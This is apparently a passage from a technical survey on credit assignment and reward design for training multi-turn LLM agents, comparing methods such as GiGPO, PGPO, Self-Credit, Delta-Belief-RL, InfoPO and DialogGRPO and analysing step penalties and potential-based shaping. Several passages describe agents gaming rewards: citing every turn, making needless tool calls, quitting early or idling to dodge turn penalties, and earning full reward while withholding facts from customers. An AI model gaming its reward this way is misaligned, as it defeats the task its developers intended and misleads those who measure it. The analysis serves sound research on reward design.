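*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced GiGPO, which gets turn-by-turn credit without a critic. It works as follows:

1. Generate a group of rollouts and calculate each one's advantage, as in GRPO.
2. Find the points where rollouts reached the same state, such as the same page of a shop.
3. Give each action taken from that state the final reward of its rollout, discounted by the number of turns that were left.
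4. Subtract the average for that state, divide by the standard deviation, and add the result to the rollout's advantage.

Suppose three rollouts reach the same page and take different actions. One succeeds three turns later, one ten turns later, and one fails. With a discount of 0.95 per turn, their values are 0.86, 0.60 and 0, and the actions get advantages of +1.04, +0.32 and −1.35. Because all three actions start from the same page, differences in what happened earlier don't affect the comparison.

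Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization*, compared GiGPO with GRPO under identical settings, averaging over three runs. In ALFWorld, GiGPO raised the success rate from 70.3% to 85.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 79.8% to 89.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model. In WebShop, it rose from 52.2% to 62.3% and from 67.2% to 74.8%, respectively. They used GiGPO as a baseline for their own method, so they had no incentive to overstate its performance.

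GiGPO gives a turn-level signal only when states recur, and if none do, it is the same as GRPO. Fang and colleagues found that even in ALFWorld, 30% to 36% of turns had no match and got no such signal. This is a serious limitation for agents that ask questions, because the state of a conversation is everything said so far, and two conversations rarely stay identical beyond the first few turns. Matching on the latest reply alone would be worse, since every "no" in Twenty Questions would count as the same state.

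Results on search tasks are mixed. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared GiGPO with GRPO on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions that require many searches of a fixed document collection. With a 32-billion-parameter model, GiGPO scored 38.2% and GRPO 33.3%, but with an 8-billion-parameter model, GiGPO scored slightly lower, at 26.1% to GRPO's 27.7%. On GAIA, another set of research questions, GiGPO scored 13.3% and GRPO 34.3%.

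#### Finding good actions in failed rollouts

GiGPO has another weakness, which *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is designed to fix. Every action in a failed rollout has a final reward of 0, so if two failed rollouts pass through the same state, GiGPO gives the actions they take there the same credit, even if one was a step towards the goal and the other was useless. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. Two rollouts reach the closed cabinet and later fail, but one opens the cabinet while the other repeats the command to go to it.

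PGPO estimates the value of each state as the average discounted final reward of the rollouts that passed through it. The credit for an action is the value of the next state minus the value of the current one, the same calculation a critic makes. If rollouts that opened the cabinet often succeeded, opening it gets credit even in a rollout that failed later. PGPO standardises this credit among actions from the same state and adds it to GiGPO's turn-level credit, with more weight on tasks where few rollouts succeed.

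Zheng and colleagues report that PGPO performs strongly overall against recent group-based methods in ALFWorld and WebShop, with almost no extra computation. But it can't help when every rollout fails. Every state then has a value of 0, so there are no differences to reward, even though the weight on PGPO's extra credit is at its maximum.

#### Using a map of past successes

ProAS uses its map of valid steps to adjust GRPO's advantages directly. In a rollout with a positive advantage, any action that doesn't match the map gets an advantage of zero. In a rollout with a negative advantage, the penalty for each action depends on how many actions from that point on failed to make progress. The reasoning is that an early mistake often causes later ones.

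Ding, Wan and colleagues tested this idea on one failed ALFWorld rollout. They went back to a chosen turn, forbade the original action and let the model continue 50 times. The model recovered 24% of the time when the original rollout had 47 unproductive actions from that turn on, and never when it had only four.

Suppose a failed rollout has one useful action followed by three useless ones. Under this rule, the counts are 3, 3, 2 and 1, so the useful action gets the same penalty as the first useless one and three times the penalty of the last.

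Even so, ProAS raised GRPO's success rate in ALFWorld by 16.7 percentage points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its largest reported gain. Combined with GiGPO, it reached 94.3% with a 7-billion-parameter model. Part of the improvement may come from extra information, because ProAS starts its map of states from successful episodes collected in advance. ALFWorld is a household simulation with a limited set of states to map, unlike an open conversation.

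#### Asking the model which turns mattered

Self-Credit is designed for long searches. When an episode's text gets too long, the model replaces it with a summary and cites the turns that provided the important evidence. Cited turns in a successful rollout get extra credit. A model could exploit this by citing everything, so Yin and colleagues check the citations against the other rollouts in the group, treating two searches as the same if they return largely the same documents. If at least two successful rollouts and no failed ones cite a turn, the turn gets a further bonus. If both successful and failed rollouts cite it, the turn loses the extra credit. If at least two failed rollouts and no successful ones cite it, the turn's penalty can increase.

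On BrowseComp-Plus, Self-Credit scored 40.6% with the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 32.1% for the best competing methods and 27.7% for GRPO. With the 32-billion-parameter model, it scored 47.0%, compared with 41.4% and 33.3%. Self-Credit's lead over GRPO overstates the credit rule's contribution, because GRPO had no summaries. A method that used summaries but gave every turn equal credit scored 32.1% and 36.9%, which leaves gains of 8.5 and 10.1 points from the credit rule. Yin and colleagues averaged over three runs, but the test set has only 83 questions.

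The comparison between rollouts seems essential. Without the extra penalty for turns cited only in failures, the scores fell to 26.5% and 34.9%, and the smaller model searched too much and didn't learn to commit to an answer.

Each of these group-based methods needs at least one success in the group. They can make better use of a success, but they don't make the first one more likely.

### The case for rewarding only the result

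Zhao and colleagues deliberately kept their reward simple. An agent earned 1 for completing the customer's task according to the instructions and 0 otherwise. Other developers of tool-using agents often add rewards for correct formatting, choosing the expected tool or making calls that run without errors. Zhao and colleagues worry that such rewards discourage trial and error, and they give two arguments for leaving them out.

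Their first argument is that a terminal reward allows varied dialogues. One agent might look up an order before asking what is wrong, and another might ask first, but both earn 1 if they solve the problem. An intermediate reward reflects the designer's idea of how the conversation should go, so it can penalise a good approach that the designer didn't think of. This matters especially with users, because the sensible next step depends on what the user has just said.

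A terminal reward also leaves less to exploit. An agent that earns reward for successful tool calls can collect it by making unnecessary calls, but an agent that earns reward only for completing the task has to complete it. The designer also doesn't have to decide how much a useful step is worth compared with success, so there is no risk of setting that value too high.

The results show that a reward given only at the end can work. Zhao and colleagues trained on only 165 tasks, all from an earlier version of TAU2-Bench. Training raised the 32-billion-parameter model's success on TAU2-Bench from 50.2% to 67.3% in retail and from 23.5% to 45.4% in airline support, although these gains include the effect of the warm-up. They didn't train a version with intermediate rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether their simple reward is better.

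A terminal reward is also only as good as its test of success. The original benchmark required agents to tell the customer certain facts, such as how many items were in stock. Zhao and colleagues dropped this requirement during training because it made tool use harder to learn. As a result, an agent could earn full reward without giving the customer those facts.

A reward that doesn't depend on how the agent reached the goal allows for varied dialogues, but it also doesn't penalize wasted questions, which is why credit assignment is hard. Zhao and colleagues could still use such a reward because their agents succeeded often enough to learn from. After the warm-up, the 32-billion-parameter model completed 58.9% of the retail tasks and 36.0% of the airline tasks in the earlier benchmark. If all tasks in a domain were equally hard, fewer than 3% of their groups of eight would provide no learning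 signal, compared with 92% for a model that succeeds 1% of the time.

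## Does it help to reward turns before the outcome is known?

Intermediate rewards score turns separately, so they can help when groups give no signal and when every turn gets equal credit. Unlike a TextWorld game, a conversation has no known solution to measure progress against, so a designer has to reward something measurable that usually goes with progress. Recent methods reward a turn if the reply raises the probability a model gives to the right answer, changes what the agent does next, reveals missing facts, or contains the answer. These rewards raised success rates in most of the published experiments. They can also change which policy is best, because the agent gets rewards for turns that never lead to success.

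### Rewarding a change in belief

Auzina and colleagues call their method Delta-Belief-RL. The training program knows the secret word and uses it to score each question. After every reply, it takes the conversation so far, adds the beginning of a guess ("Is the secret"), and reads off the probability that the questioner would complete the guess with the right word. This probability is the agent's belief, b. The agent never sees the word. The basic score for turn t is

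ΔBeliefₜ = log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁

A question that raises the belief in the right word from 1% to 2% scores 0.69 with natural logarithms, and so does one that raises it from 40% to 80%. An early question can therefore score well while the right word is still very unlikely.

For an ideal agent, this score would on average match the information measure used earlier for yes-or-no questions. If the agent's probabilities are exactly right, the answers are always true, and the answer is yes with probability p, then a yes multiplies the agent's belief in the secret word by 1/p and a no multiplies it by 1/(1 − p). Averaging the score over the two answers gives the earlier formula. The belief in the secret word would also never fall, because a true answer can't be evidence against it.

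Real models are much less orderly. Auzina and colleagues report changes in a single turn from about −22 to +24, so one reply can multiply or divide the belief by billions. By comparison, going from 2,000 equally likely words to certainty about one takes a total change of only 7.6.

The full reward for a turn is

rₜ = outcome + λ · max(ΔBeliefₜ, 0) − penalties

Every turn of the game receives the outcome reward, which is 2 for a win and 0 for a loss. The weight λ is 0.1 in the best version. The max clips the belief reward at zero, so a turn is not penalized for lowering the belief. The penalties are 0.05 per turn, 1 for a repeated question and 5 for an invalid one. A question that doubles the belief earns a belief reward of 0.07, slightly more than the per-turn penalty.

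Delta-Belief-RL also changes how GRPO calculates advantages. The model plays 16 games with the same word, and training compares each turn with the same-numbered turn in the other games. Suppose four games are all lost, and on turn 5 the belief quadruples in one, doubles in another, stays the same in a third and halves in the last. If no other penalties apply, those turns get advantages of about +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. Standard GRPO with a reward only for winning would give all four turns an advantage of zero.

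Dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ in this example. The weight λ makes the belief reward small compared with a win, but when every game in the group fails, the rewards differ only by belief changes and penalties, and GRPO scales those differences up to full size.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the games have reached different positions by turn 5. A game in which the belief is already 90% can gain at most 0.11 more, while one that has made no progress can still gain a lot. A sensible question in the game that is further along may therefore get a negative advantage.

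### How much the belief reward helped

Auzina and colleagues first checked whether the score tracked progress. They measured the beliefs of Qwen3 models on games that DeepSeek-V3.2 had played, and found that belief in the secret word rose over time, and faster in games that ended in a win. They also had models propose eight questions at every turn and picked the one whose answer raised that belief most. This improved the success rate for models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Picking questions this way requires knowing the secret word, so it can't be used in real games, but the improvement suggests that the score is worth training on.

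They then trained the two smaller models, first with a warm-up on 8,918 example turns from games with 341 words, then with reinforcement learning on 1,000 other words. The final test used 433 words that did not appear in training, and each model played every word eight times.

| Training | Games won, 1.7B | Games won, 4B | Words found at least once in 8 games, 1.7B | Same, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
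| Supervised warm-up only | 9.97% | 13.34% | 32.03% | 36.87% |
| Warm-up and GRPO | 16.54% | 24.36% | 45.73% | 59.12% |
| Warm-up and Delta-Belief-RL | 24.80% | 33.72% | 53.10% | 63.97% |

Delta-Belief-RL beat GRPO by 8.3 percentage points with the smaller model and 9.4 with the larger one. (The paper's appendix gives 35.65% instead of 33.72% for the larger model, without explaining the difference. That would make the lead 11.3 points.)

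Hard words may explain much of the gain. After its warm-up, the 1.7-billion-parameter model had a 10% success rate. If every word had been equally hard, it would have found about 57% of the words at least once in eight games each. It found only 32%, so there must have been many words it almost never found. On those words, a terminal reward gives the model very little to learn from, but a belief reward still separates better questions from worse ones. Auzina and colleagues don't break down the gains by difficulty, so this is a guess.

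The comparison with GRPO also changes two things at once. Delta-Belief-RL added the belief reward and calculated advantages turn by turn, while the GRPO baseline gave one advantage to the whole game. Both penalized using turns. Auzina and colleagues compared different mixtures of reward terms, and the full mixture did best on the training words, but the main results don't show how much of the gain would remain with turn-by-turn advantages and no belief reward.

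It's also unclear whether the smaller model learned to ask more informative questions. The 4-billion-parameter model's belief in the right word rose faster after Delta-Belief-RL than after GRPO. There was no visible difference for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, although its success rate was 8 points higher with Delta-Belief-RL. Both models stopped repeating questions sooner under Delta-Belief-RL, which could account for part of the improvement. Success rates can't show whether the questions became more informative, and evaluation in this field still focuses on whether whole episodes succeed, according to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026).

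Training was stable when the belief reward's weight, λ, was 0.05 and worked best at 0.1, but collapsed at 0.5 and above. A single turn that multiplies the belief by 150 earns 2.5 at λ = 0.5, more than the 2 for winning, but 0.5 at λ = 0.1. Even at λ = 0.1, the largest jump that Auzina and colleagues report would earn 2.4, which is also more than the reward for winning.

Training also went noticeably worse without clipping, because large and often negative belief changes could outweigh the reward for winning. Squashing all changes into a fixed range with the tanh function did worse than clipping too, apparently because it removed too much of the difference between good and very good questions. A version that rewarded only increases, but rescaled them, did almost as well as simple clipping.

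### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Reinforcement learning has a well-known result about when a designer can add intermediate rewards without changing the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied rewards for moving from a state s to the next state s′ that have the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ is any function that gives each state a number, and γ is the discount. In a conversation, the state includes everything said so far. Adding F to the original rewards is called potential-based shaping, and it keeps every optimal policy optimal.

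The reason is easiest to see without discounting, so that γ = 1. If an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the extra rewards add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

All the values in between cancel. If Φ is also zero whenever an episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't influence. From any later state s, the extra rewards still to come add up to −Φ(s), whatever the agent does next. They change the value of every available action by the same amount, so the best action stays the same.

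*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, without further assumptions about the task, any non-potential-based reward added to transitions makes a worse policy optimal in some environment. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures of earlier shaping schemes to such rewards.

The theorem covers only the best policy, not how fast the agent learns. In standard GRPO, shaping that meets the theorem's conditions has no effect. All rollouts in a group start from the same state, so the extra rewards add the same constant to each return, and GRPO removes that constant when it subtracts the group's mean. Such shaping can help only if training uses it to give different credit to different turns. For example, if Φ estimates the chance of success, the extra reward for each turn before the last is the change in that estimate, which is the same credit a critic would assign.

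### Why the theorem doesn't cover Delta-Belief-RL

Rewards for belief changes look like potential-based shaping, with the logarithm of the belief as Φ. Without clipping, they add up to the final log-belief minus the initial one. Suppose the belief in the right word goes from 0.1 to 0.4, back to 0.1, and then to 0.4 again. The rewards are +1.39, −1.39 and +1.39, which add up to 1.39, the same as the agent would have earned by going from 0.1 to 0.4 in one turn.

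Clipping removes the negative term, so the total becomes 2.77 and the agent is rewarded twice for the same progress. In general, a clipped reward includes every rise in belief but none of the falls, so a game with large swings produces more reward than one with steady progress to the same point.

Random fluctuations in the belief are enough to distort the reward, even though the agent would find it hard to push the belief down and up on purpose without knowing the secret word. Suppose a useless question is equally likely to raise or lower the log-belief by 1. Its average effect on the log-belief is zero, but its average reward is 0.5 because clipping counts a decrease as zero. Multiplied by λ, the reward is 0.05, which cancels the penalty for using a turn, so the penalty no longer discourages the question.

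Delta-Belief-RL wouldn't satisfy the theorem even without clipping, because it never sets the potential to zero at the end of the game. A lost game that ends with a belief of 0.4 earns about 0.37 more than a lost game that starts at the same belief and ends at 0.01. This may well help a weak model learn, but it changes the objective by also rewarding the agent for coming close to winning.

Delta-Belief-RL's training also departs from the theorem's assumptions. The theorem is about the sum of all later rewards, but Delta-Belief-RL credits a question only for its own belief change and the outcome of the game, not for the belief gains it makes possible on later turns. The theorem assumes a fixed potential function, but here the potential comes from the model being trained, so it changes with every update.

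The potential depends on a hidden word, but this is harmless because the cancellation works separately for every word. The method can still be good without meeting the theorem's conditions, but its designers have to rely on experiments to show that the agent still learns to win. In their tests, the agent won more often. The unclipped version comes closer to meeting the conditions but trained worse.

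### Which model should measure the gain?

Auzina and colleagues argue that a question's value depends on who asks it, because a reply that helps one agent may give another no new information. Basing the reward on the agent's own belief accounts for this, but it also ties the reward to the model's changing weights. If an update alters the probabilities that the model gives to certain words, the same question and reply can earn a different reward.

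Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, avoid this drift by having a frozen model do the scoring. Their method, CIGAsk, trains an agent to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. A user might ask for a company's operating loss, for instance, when the table lists figures for two years. The reward for a clarifying question is

log P(right answer, given the user's reply) − log P(right answer, with the reply removed)

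A frozen reference model calculates both probabilities. The result stays between −0.5 and 2, which limits the effect of a single surprising reply. Because the result can be negative, a reply that makes the right answer less likely can still lower the reward.

CIGAsk calculates the advantages for these rewards separately from those for the final result. An agent that asks a slightly helpful question can therefore get a negative advantage if the other questions in the group helped more. This teaches the agent which questions are better but gives it little reason to ask at all, and none if no rollout in the group asks. Li and colleagues therefore add a reward at the end. The agent gains 0.3 if it asks at least once about an ambiguous question, and loses 0.3 if it fails to ask about an ambiguous one or asks about a clear one. It gets nothing extra for answering a clear question directly. This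 requires every question in the training data to be labelled as ambiguous or clear.

They trained Qwen2.5 models and scored answers from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the right answer. On 1,952 questions about financial tables, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.795, compared with 0.581 after supervised training alone. It asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones, while the supervised model never asked. On a set of mostly ambiguous general-knowledge questions, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 10.9% to 51.1%.

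Most of that improvement can't be credited to the information reward, because the comparison model asked no questions. Li and colleagues found that answers after a clarification got worse without the information reward, and that the agent asked about far fewer ambiguous questions without the bonus for asking at the right time. The two rewards therefore appear to serve different purposes. No direct test shows whether a reward computed from a frozen model works better than one computed from the agent's own belief, since CIGAsk and Delta-Belief-RL differ in nearly everything else. A frozen model also can't identify a reply as useful if only the trained agent has learned how to use it.

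### Rewarding replies that change the next action

Both methods need the right answer during training, but many requests have no single right answer. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring how much a reply changes what the agent does next.

Suppose the agent asks for a travel date, the user replies "Friday", and the agent then searches for Friday flights. The training program calculates how probable that search was given the reply. It then replaces the reply with "No information found" and recalculates the probability of the same search. The difference between the two log-probabilities, averaged over the tokens of the search, is the reward for having asked about the date. If the agent would have run the same search without the reply, the reward is close to zero.

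Kong and colleagues prove that a reward of this kind equals, on average, the mutual information between the reply and the next action, which measures how much one tells you about the other. The proof compares the real reply with an average over all possible replies, which they approximate in practice with the placeholder. They also prove that an agent must earn a minimum total of this reward to succeed reliably. If it has to identify one of M equally likely goals without error, the minimum is log M. For eight goals, this is 3 bits, the same as three perfect questions.

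Meeting the minimum is not sufficient, because a misleading reply also changes the agent's next action, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the change was for the better. InfoPO therefore lowers the weight of the information reward when the task reward already separates the rollouts in a group. The weight is highest when all rollouts in the group have the same outcome. Early in training, they did in 31% to 42% of groups on two of the three benchmarks, and in 76% to 81% on the third, the customer-service benchmark TAU2-Bench.

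Kong and colleagues trained without a warm-up and averaged 13 scores across the benchmarks. (One of these scores goes above 1, so the averages aren't success rates.)

| Version | Qwen2.5, 7B | Qwen3, 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| Best other training method | 0.410 | 0.416 |
| InfoPO | 0.455 | 0.481 |
| InfoPO with a fixed weight | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| InfoPO with no task reward | 0.312 | 0.319 |

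The clearest gain was in collaborative programming, where the 7-billion-parameter model completed 42.6% of tasks, versus 35.2% for the best alternative. On TAU2-Bench it led by less than two percentage points in each of the three subject areas, even though that benchmark had the most groups with identical outcomes. When the information reward had a fixed weight, the larger model did slightly worse than the best competing method, so the reward helped that model only when the weight could fall.

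The row with no task reward covers agents rewarded only for gaining information. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than it had before, and the 4-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower. Both did far worse than with the full reward.

The extra probability calculations made training take about 1.6 times as long on average. They required no further conversations with the simulated user, because the program scores existing text.

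### Looking beyond the next reply

Rewarding immediate gain can encourage the myopic play that the eight-candidate game illustrated. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, tested how much this matters. They took complete requests to a commercial assistant, removed the goal or the details, and kept a list of the missing facts. A simulated user reveals a fact only if the agent asks about it, so progress can be measured by counting the revealed facts, without estimating anyone's beliefs.

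Their method, DialogGRPO, prepares all the conversations before training. A stronger model that can see the missing facts proposes several questions at each point, and the simulated user answers them. The result is a map in which each position is the set of facts known so far. The reward for a question has two parts:

- an immediate reward for the number of new facts, up to a cap, so that one very broad question can't dominate the comparison
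- a lookahead reward, which is the average final score of several continuations from the resulting position, minus a charge for each further turn

Training compares questions asked from the same position, a condition Delta-Belief-RL can't guarantee. A question that reveals nothing gets the average lookahead reward at its position, minus the penalty for one turn.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model than most in this field. Their main measure, scored from 0 to 1, compares the facts reflected in the final answer with the full list. A "vague goal" request leaves out only what the user wants done, while a "very vague" request also leaves out most of the details.

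| Version | Vague goal | Very vague |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Supervised training on the best conversations | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| DialogGRPO | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| DialogGRPO without lookahead | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| DialogGRPO without the immediate reward | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Removing the lookahead reward hurt the final answers more than removing the immediate reward. An agent trained with only the immediate reward still uncovered almost as many facts per question (0.74 instead of 0.76 for requests with a vague goal), but its final answers were worse than after supervised training alone. The facts it collected quickly evidently did not always lead to a good answer.

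The trained agent asked a question for about 90% of vague requests, up from 2% or less, and for only 5% of complete ones. Some of this improvement comes from the stronger model, which wrote every question the agent learned from and knew what the vague requests were missing. The agent scored 0.04 higher than supervised training on both kinds of request, which is a better estimate of what the turn rewards added. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated user was unusually cooperative, so the gains would probably be smaller with real users.

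A lookahead reward requires an estimate of what happens later. DialogGRPO can make this estimate with little compute because a small set of facts describes each position, and different conversations often lead to the same set. In Twenty Questions, each position is a unique conversation, so the training program would have to play several more games from every turn or train a critic.

### Rewarding events that a program can check

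In some tasks, a program can verify intermediate events without estimating beliefs or asking another model. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which the agent can search Wikipedia once and must then answer a trivia question. The search earns 0.2 if the command works and another 0.5 if the results contain the right answer. The final response has its own rewards, mainly for being correct.

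They compared three ways to train the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. With rewards only for the final response, the model stopped searching and gave exactly correct answers 0% of the time. When they added the search rewards to each rollout's total, this accuracy was 33%. When they used the same rewards but calculated the advantage for the search separately, it was 50%. The separate calculation gave the search turn credit for both the search and the final result, and the answer turn credit only for the final result.

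The first version's 0% probably exaggerates the value of the search rewards. The untrained model was right about 5% of the time, so training had broken down completely. The 0% also doesn't match the paper's abstract, which gives 20% to 30% for the baselines. Comparing 33% with 50% is more informative, because those two versions had the same rewards and differed only in which turns got the credit. This comparison also suggests that turn-by-turn advantages could explain part of Delta-Belief-RL's lead over GRPO.

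This approach is simple, but it depends on having an event worth rewarding. Finding the right answer in the search results is close to the goal, but a working search command is much further from it because it can search for the wrong thing and still earn 0.2. The task had two turns, and Zeng and colleagues leave longer tasks to future work.

### Information is also a proxy

Even a perfect measure of information can rank questions wrongly when turns are limited. Suppose seven candidates remain. One has a probability of 0.26, another 0.24, and the other five have 0.10 each. The agent can ask one more yes-or-no question and must then guess.

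The most informative question is whether the answer is one of the top two. Both replies have a probability of 0.5, so the question yields 1 bit of information. The agent then guesses the first candidate after a yes, or one of the other five after a no. Its chance of being right is 0.26 + 0.10, or 36%.

Another question could group the first candidate with two of the unlikely ones, and the second with the other three. The two groups then have probabilities of 0.46 and 0.54, so the question yields 0.995 bits. But the agent can now guess the first candidate after one reply and the second after the other, which gives it a 50% chance (0.26 + 0.24) of being right.

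With more questions left, the gap between the two can close and open again. The table assumes the best possible questions afterwards.

| Questions left, including this one | Top two together (1 bit) | Top two apart (0.995 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 50% |
| 2 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 90% | 100% |

With no turn limit, an agent needs 2.7 questions on average to find the answer with either opening. Information is a good guide to how many questions an agent will need, but under a turn cap, the chance of finishing in time matters instead.

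A terminal reward can easily correct this mistake. With Delta-Belief-RL's settings, the expected reward for winning is 0.28 higher for the better question, while the information reward is only about 0.0003 higher for the more informative one. The correction disappears in groups where every game fails, because only the information reward and the penalties remain. An intermediate reward also has the most influence in these groups.

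A designer can also reserve some turns for guessing. *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations* (Chopra and Shah, 2025) describes a system that does this. It plans its questions by searching a tree of possible conversations, without training the language model. The system chooses informative questions for a fixed share of the turns, then uses the rest to ask about specific candidates. It switches sooner if two or fewer candidates remain. This prevents it from spending every turn gathering information, but doesn't guarantee the best last question. The system scores a question by how many candidates each answer would leave, ignoring how likely those candidates are. In the seven-candidate case, it would give the same immediate score to every question that splits the candidates three against four, including those that leave the two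 favourites together and lower the chance of a right guess to 36%.

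## Does charging for turns help or hinder learning?

A step penalty gives an ideal agent a good reason to stop asking questions, but it can teach a model in training either to ask better questions or to quit before it has learned to ask any. Published results are mixed, and much depends on how the agent can avoid the penalty. The penalty tends to help when the only way to avoid it is to reach the goal sooner. If the agent can also avoid it by giving up or doing nothing, it may learn to do that instead.

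### Quitting before learning to ask

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for success and loses 0.01 per turn, with a cap of 20 turns. A well-trained agent might win 80% of its games in 12 turns on average, for a return of 0.68. Early in training it might win 5% and use nearly all its turns, for a return of about −0.15. An agent that quits on its first turn gets −0.01. Training compares only the rollouts the model produces, so it can favor quitting, which is better than how the model plays now but much worse than how it could learn to play. If every game takes all 20 turns, the model has to win more than 19% of them before playing on beats quitting.

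*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes a failure of this kind in MysteryPath, a game in which the agent has to follow a hidden path. (The agents held no conversations.) One version of the reward function rewarded only success. Another also subtracted 1/128 for every step off the path, where 128 was the maximum episode length. A perfect agent never leaves the path, so the penalty doesn't change the best policy. Yet with the penalty, the success rate was zero for every type of network tested. The agents learned to avoid the penalty by moving among known safe positions until time ran out.

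Adding a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states brought two of the networks back to success rates of 55% to 60%, about what they had achieved without the per-step penalty. The size of the bonus hardly mattered, since one type was 2.6 times the penalty and another was only 0.3 times, and both worked.

The same charge caused no collapse in a second environment, MemoryS13, where the agent could not wait anywhere without being charged. If every turn is charged, the agent likewise can avoid further charges only by ending the episode, so the risk of collapse depends on whether it can end the episode without succeeding.

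### How GRPO magnifies a small charge

A tiny charge avoids the problem for the best policy, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which can turn a tiny difference in reward into a full-sized advantage. The table shows groups of four rollouts with a success reward of 1, a charge of 0.01 per turn and a cap of 20 turns. The last column gives the advantages under Dr. GRPO, which skips the division.

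| Group | GRPO advantages | Without the division |
|---|---|---|
| Wins on turns 5, 6, 7 and 8 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | +0.015, +0.005, −0.005, −0.015 |
| Wins on turns 5 and 8, two failures at the cap | +1.03, +0.97, −1.00, −1.00 | +0.58, +0.55, −0.57, −0.57 |
| Failures that quit on turns 3 and 10, two failures at the cap | +1.43, +0.45, −0.94, −0.94 | +0.10, +0.03, −0.07, −0.07 |
| Four failures at the cap | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

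Every rollout in the first row succeeds, yet the slowest gets an advantage of −1.34, which is lower than a failure gets in the second row. A penalty of 0.0001 per turn would produce the same advantages in the first row, because the returns there differ only in the number of turns penalised. In the second row, winning on turn 5 instead of turn 8 raises the advantage by only 0.05. How strongly training favours speed therefore depends mostly on whether the group contains a failure, and very little on the size of the penalty. At a success rate of 90%, about 43% of groups of eight contain only successes, and in those groups the turn penalty provides the entire training signal.

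In the third row, the charge creates a misleading signal by giving the highest advantage to the rollout that gave up first. Without the charge, all four rollouts would get zero advantage, so there would be no signal. If all four run to the cap, as in the last row, they receive the same charge, so it adds no signal.

Larger groups make this worse. When one rollout out of G beats the rest and the rest tie, its advantage is √(G − 1), however small its lead. For a group of eight this is 2.65, so if all eight fail and only one quits early, that rollout gets the same advantage as a single success would get without the turn penalty. A success in the group mostly removes the effect. If one of eight rollouts succeeds on turn 12, another quits on turn 2 and six fail at the turn limit, the success gets +2.61, the early quit +0.06 and the others −0.45. But a model that succeeds 5% of the time has no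 success in about 66% of its groups of eight.

Skipping the division reduces the distortion, since quitting then gains only the price of the turns it saves. Another option is to reward speed only in successful rollouts, so that groups of failures give no credit for failing fast. Kalyan and Andrews (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Multi-Turn Search Agents*, did this with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that answers legal questions by searching five years of Singapore court judgments. Their reward puts each outcome in its own band:

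- 1 to 2 for a correct answer with proper citations, with more for fewer turns and searches
- 0 to 1 for "I don't know"
- −1 to 0 for a wrong answer, with 0.1 of credit for each step such as finding the right document
- −2 to −1 for errors that stop a tool from running

Over training, accuracy rose from 53% to 85% and the average number of turns rose from 3.7 to 6.2, so the bonus for speed didn't prevent the model from learning to search for longer. Kalyan and Andrews report no run without the bonus, so it's unclear whether the model would otherwise have taken more turns.

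### Why step penalties helped older systems

The strongest theoretical case for charging for turns comes from work on learners much simpler than language models. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, studied Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated future rewards for each action in each state. Earlier work had concluded that a learner with no prior knowledge could need exponentially many actions to find a goal, even when every action has a predictable result. Koenig and Simmons proved that the problem becomes tractable if the designer penalizes each action or changes the initial values in the table.

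For example, an agent in a 20-step corridor might have two actions at each step, one that moves it forward and one that sends it back to the start. If only reaching the goal earns a reward and the agent's value estimates start at zero, they all stay at zero until the first success. The agent has no basis for choosing and needs about 2.1 million random actions on average to reach the goal. Charging for each turn lowers the estimate of every action the agent tries below zero, so untried actions look better. The agent then works through the alternatives systematically instead of at random. Starting with high estimates has a similar effect, because experience lowers the estimates of the actions the agent has tried.

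The effect also shows up in MountainCar, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) examines whether sending the learner back to the start at random moments speeds up learning. When the reward was −1 per step, resetting made little difference, and very frequent resetting slightly hurt learning. This penalty gave the learner information on every step, so finding the goal was no longer the bottleneck.

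A penalty for each step can be the whole reward. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave robots −1 at every time step until they reached the goal. This led to better policies than rewarding measured progress, which designers often prefer because the constant penalty seems to contain too little information. The resulting policies could beat those trained on progress rewards even when scored by those rewards. On four real robots, policies that worked from camera images learned from scratch in two to three hours. The best early sign that learning would succeed was how often the initial policy reached the goal by chance.

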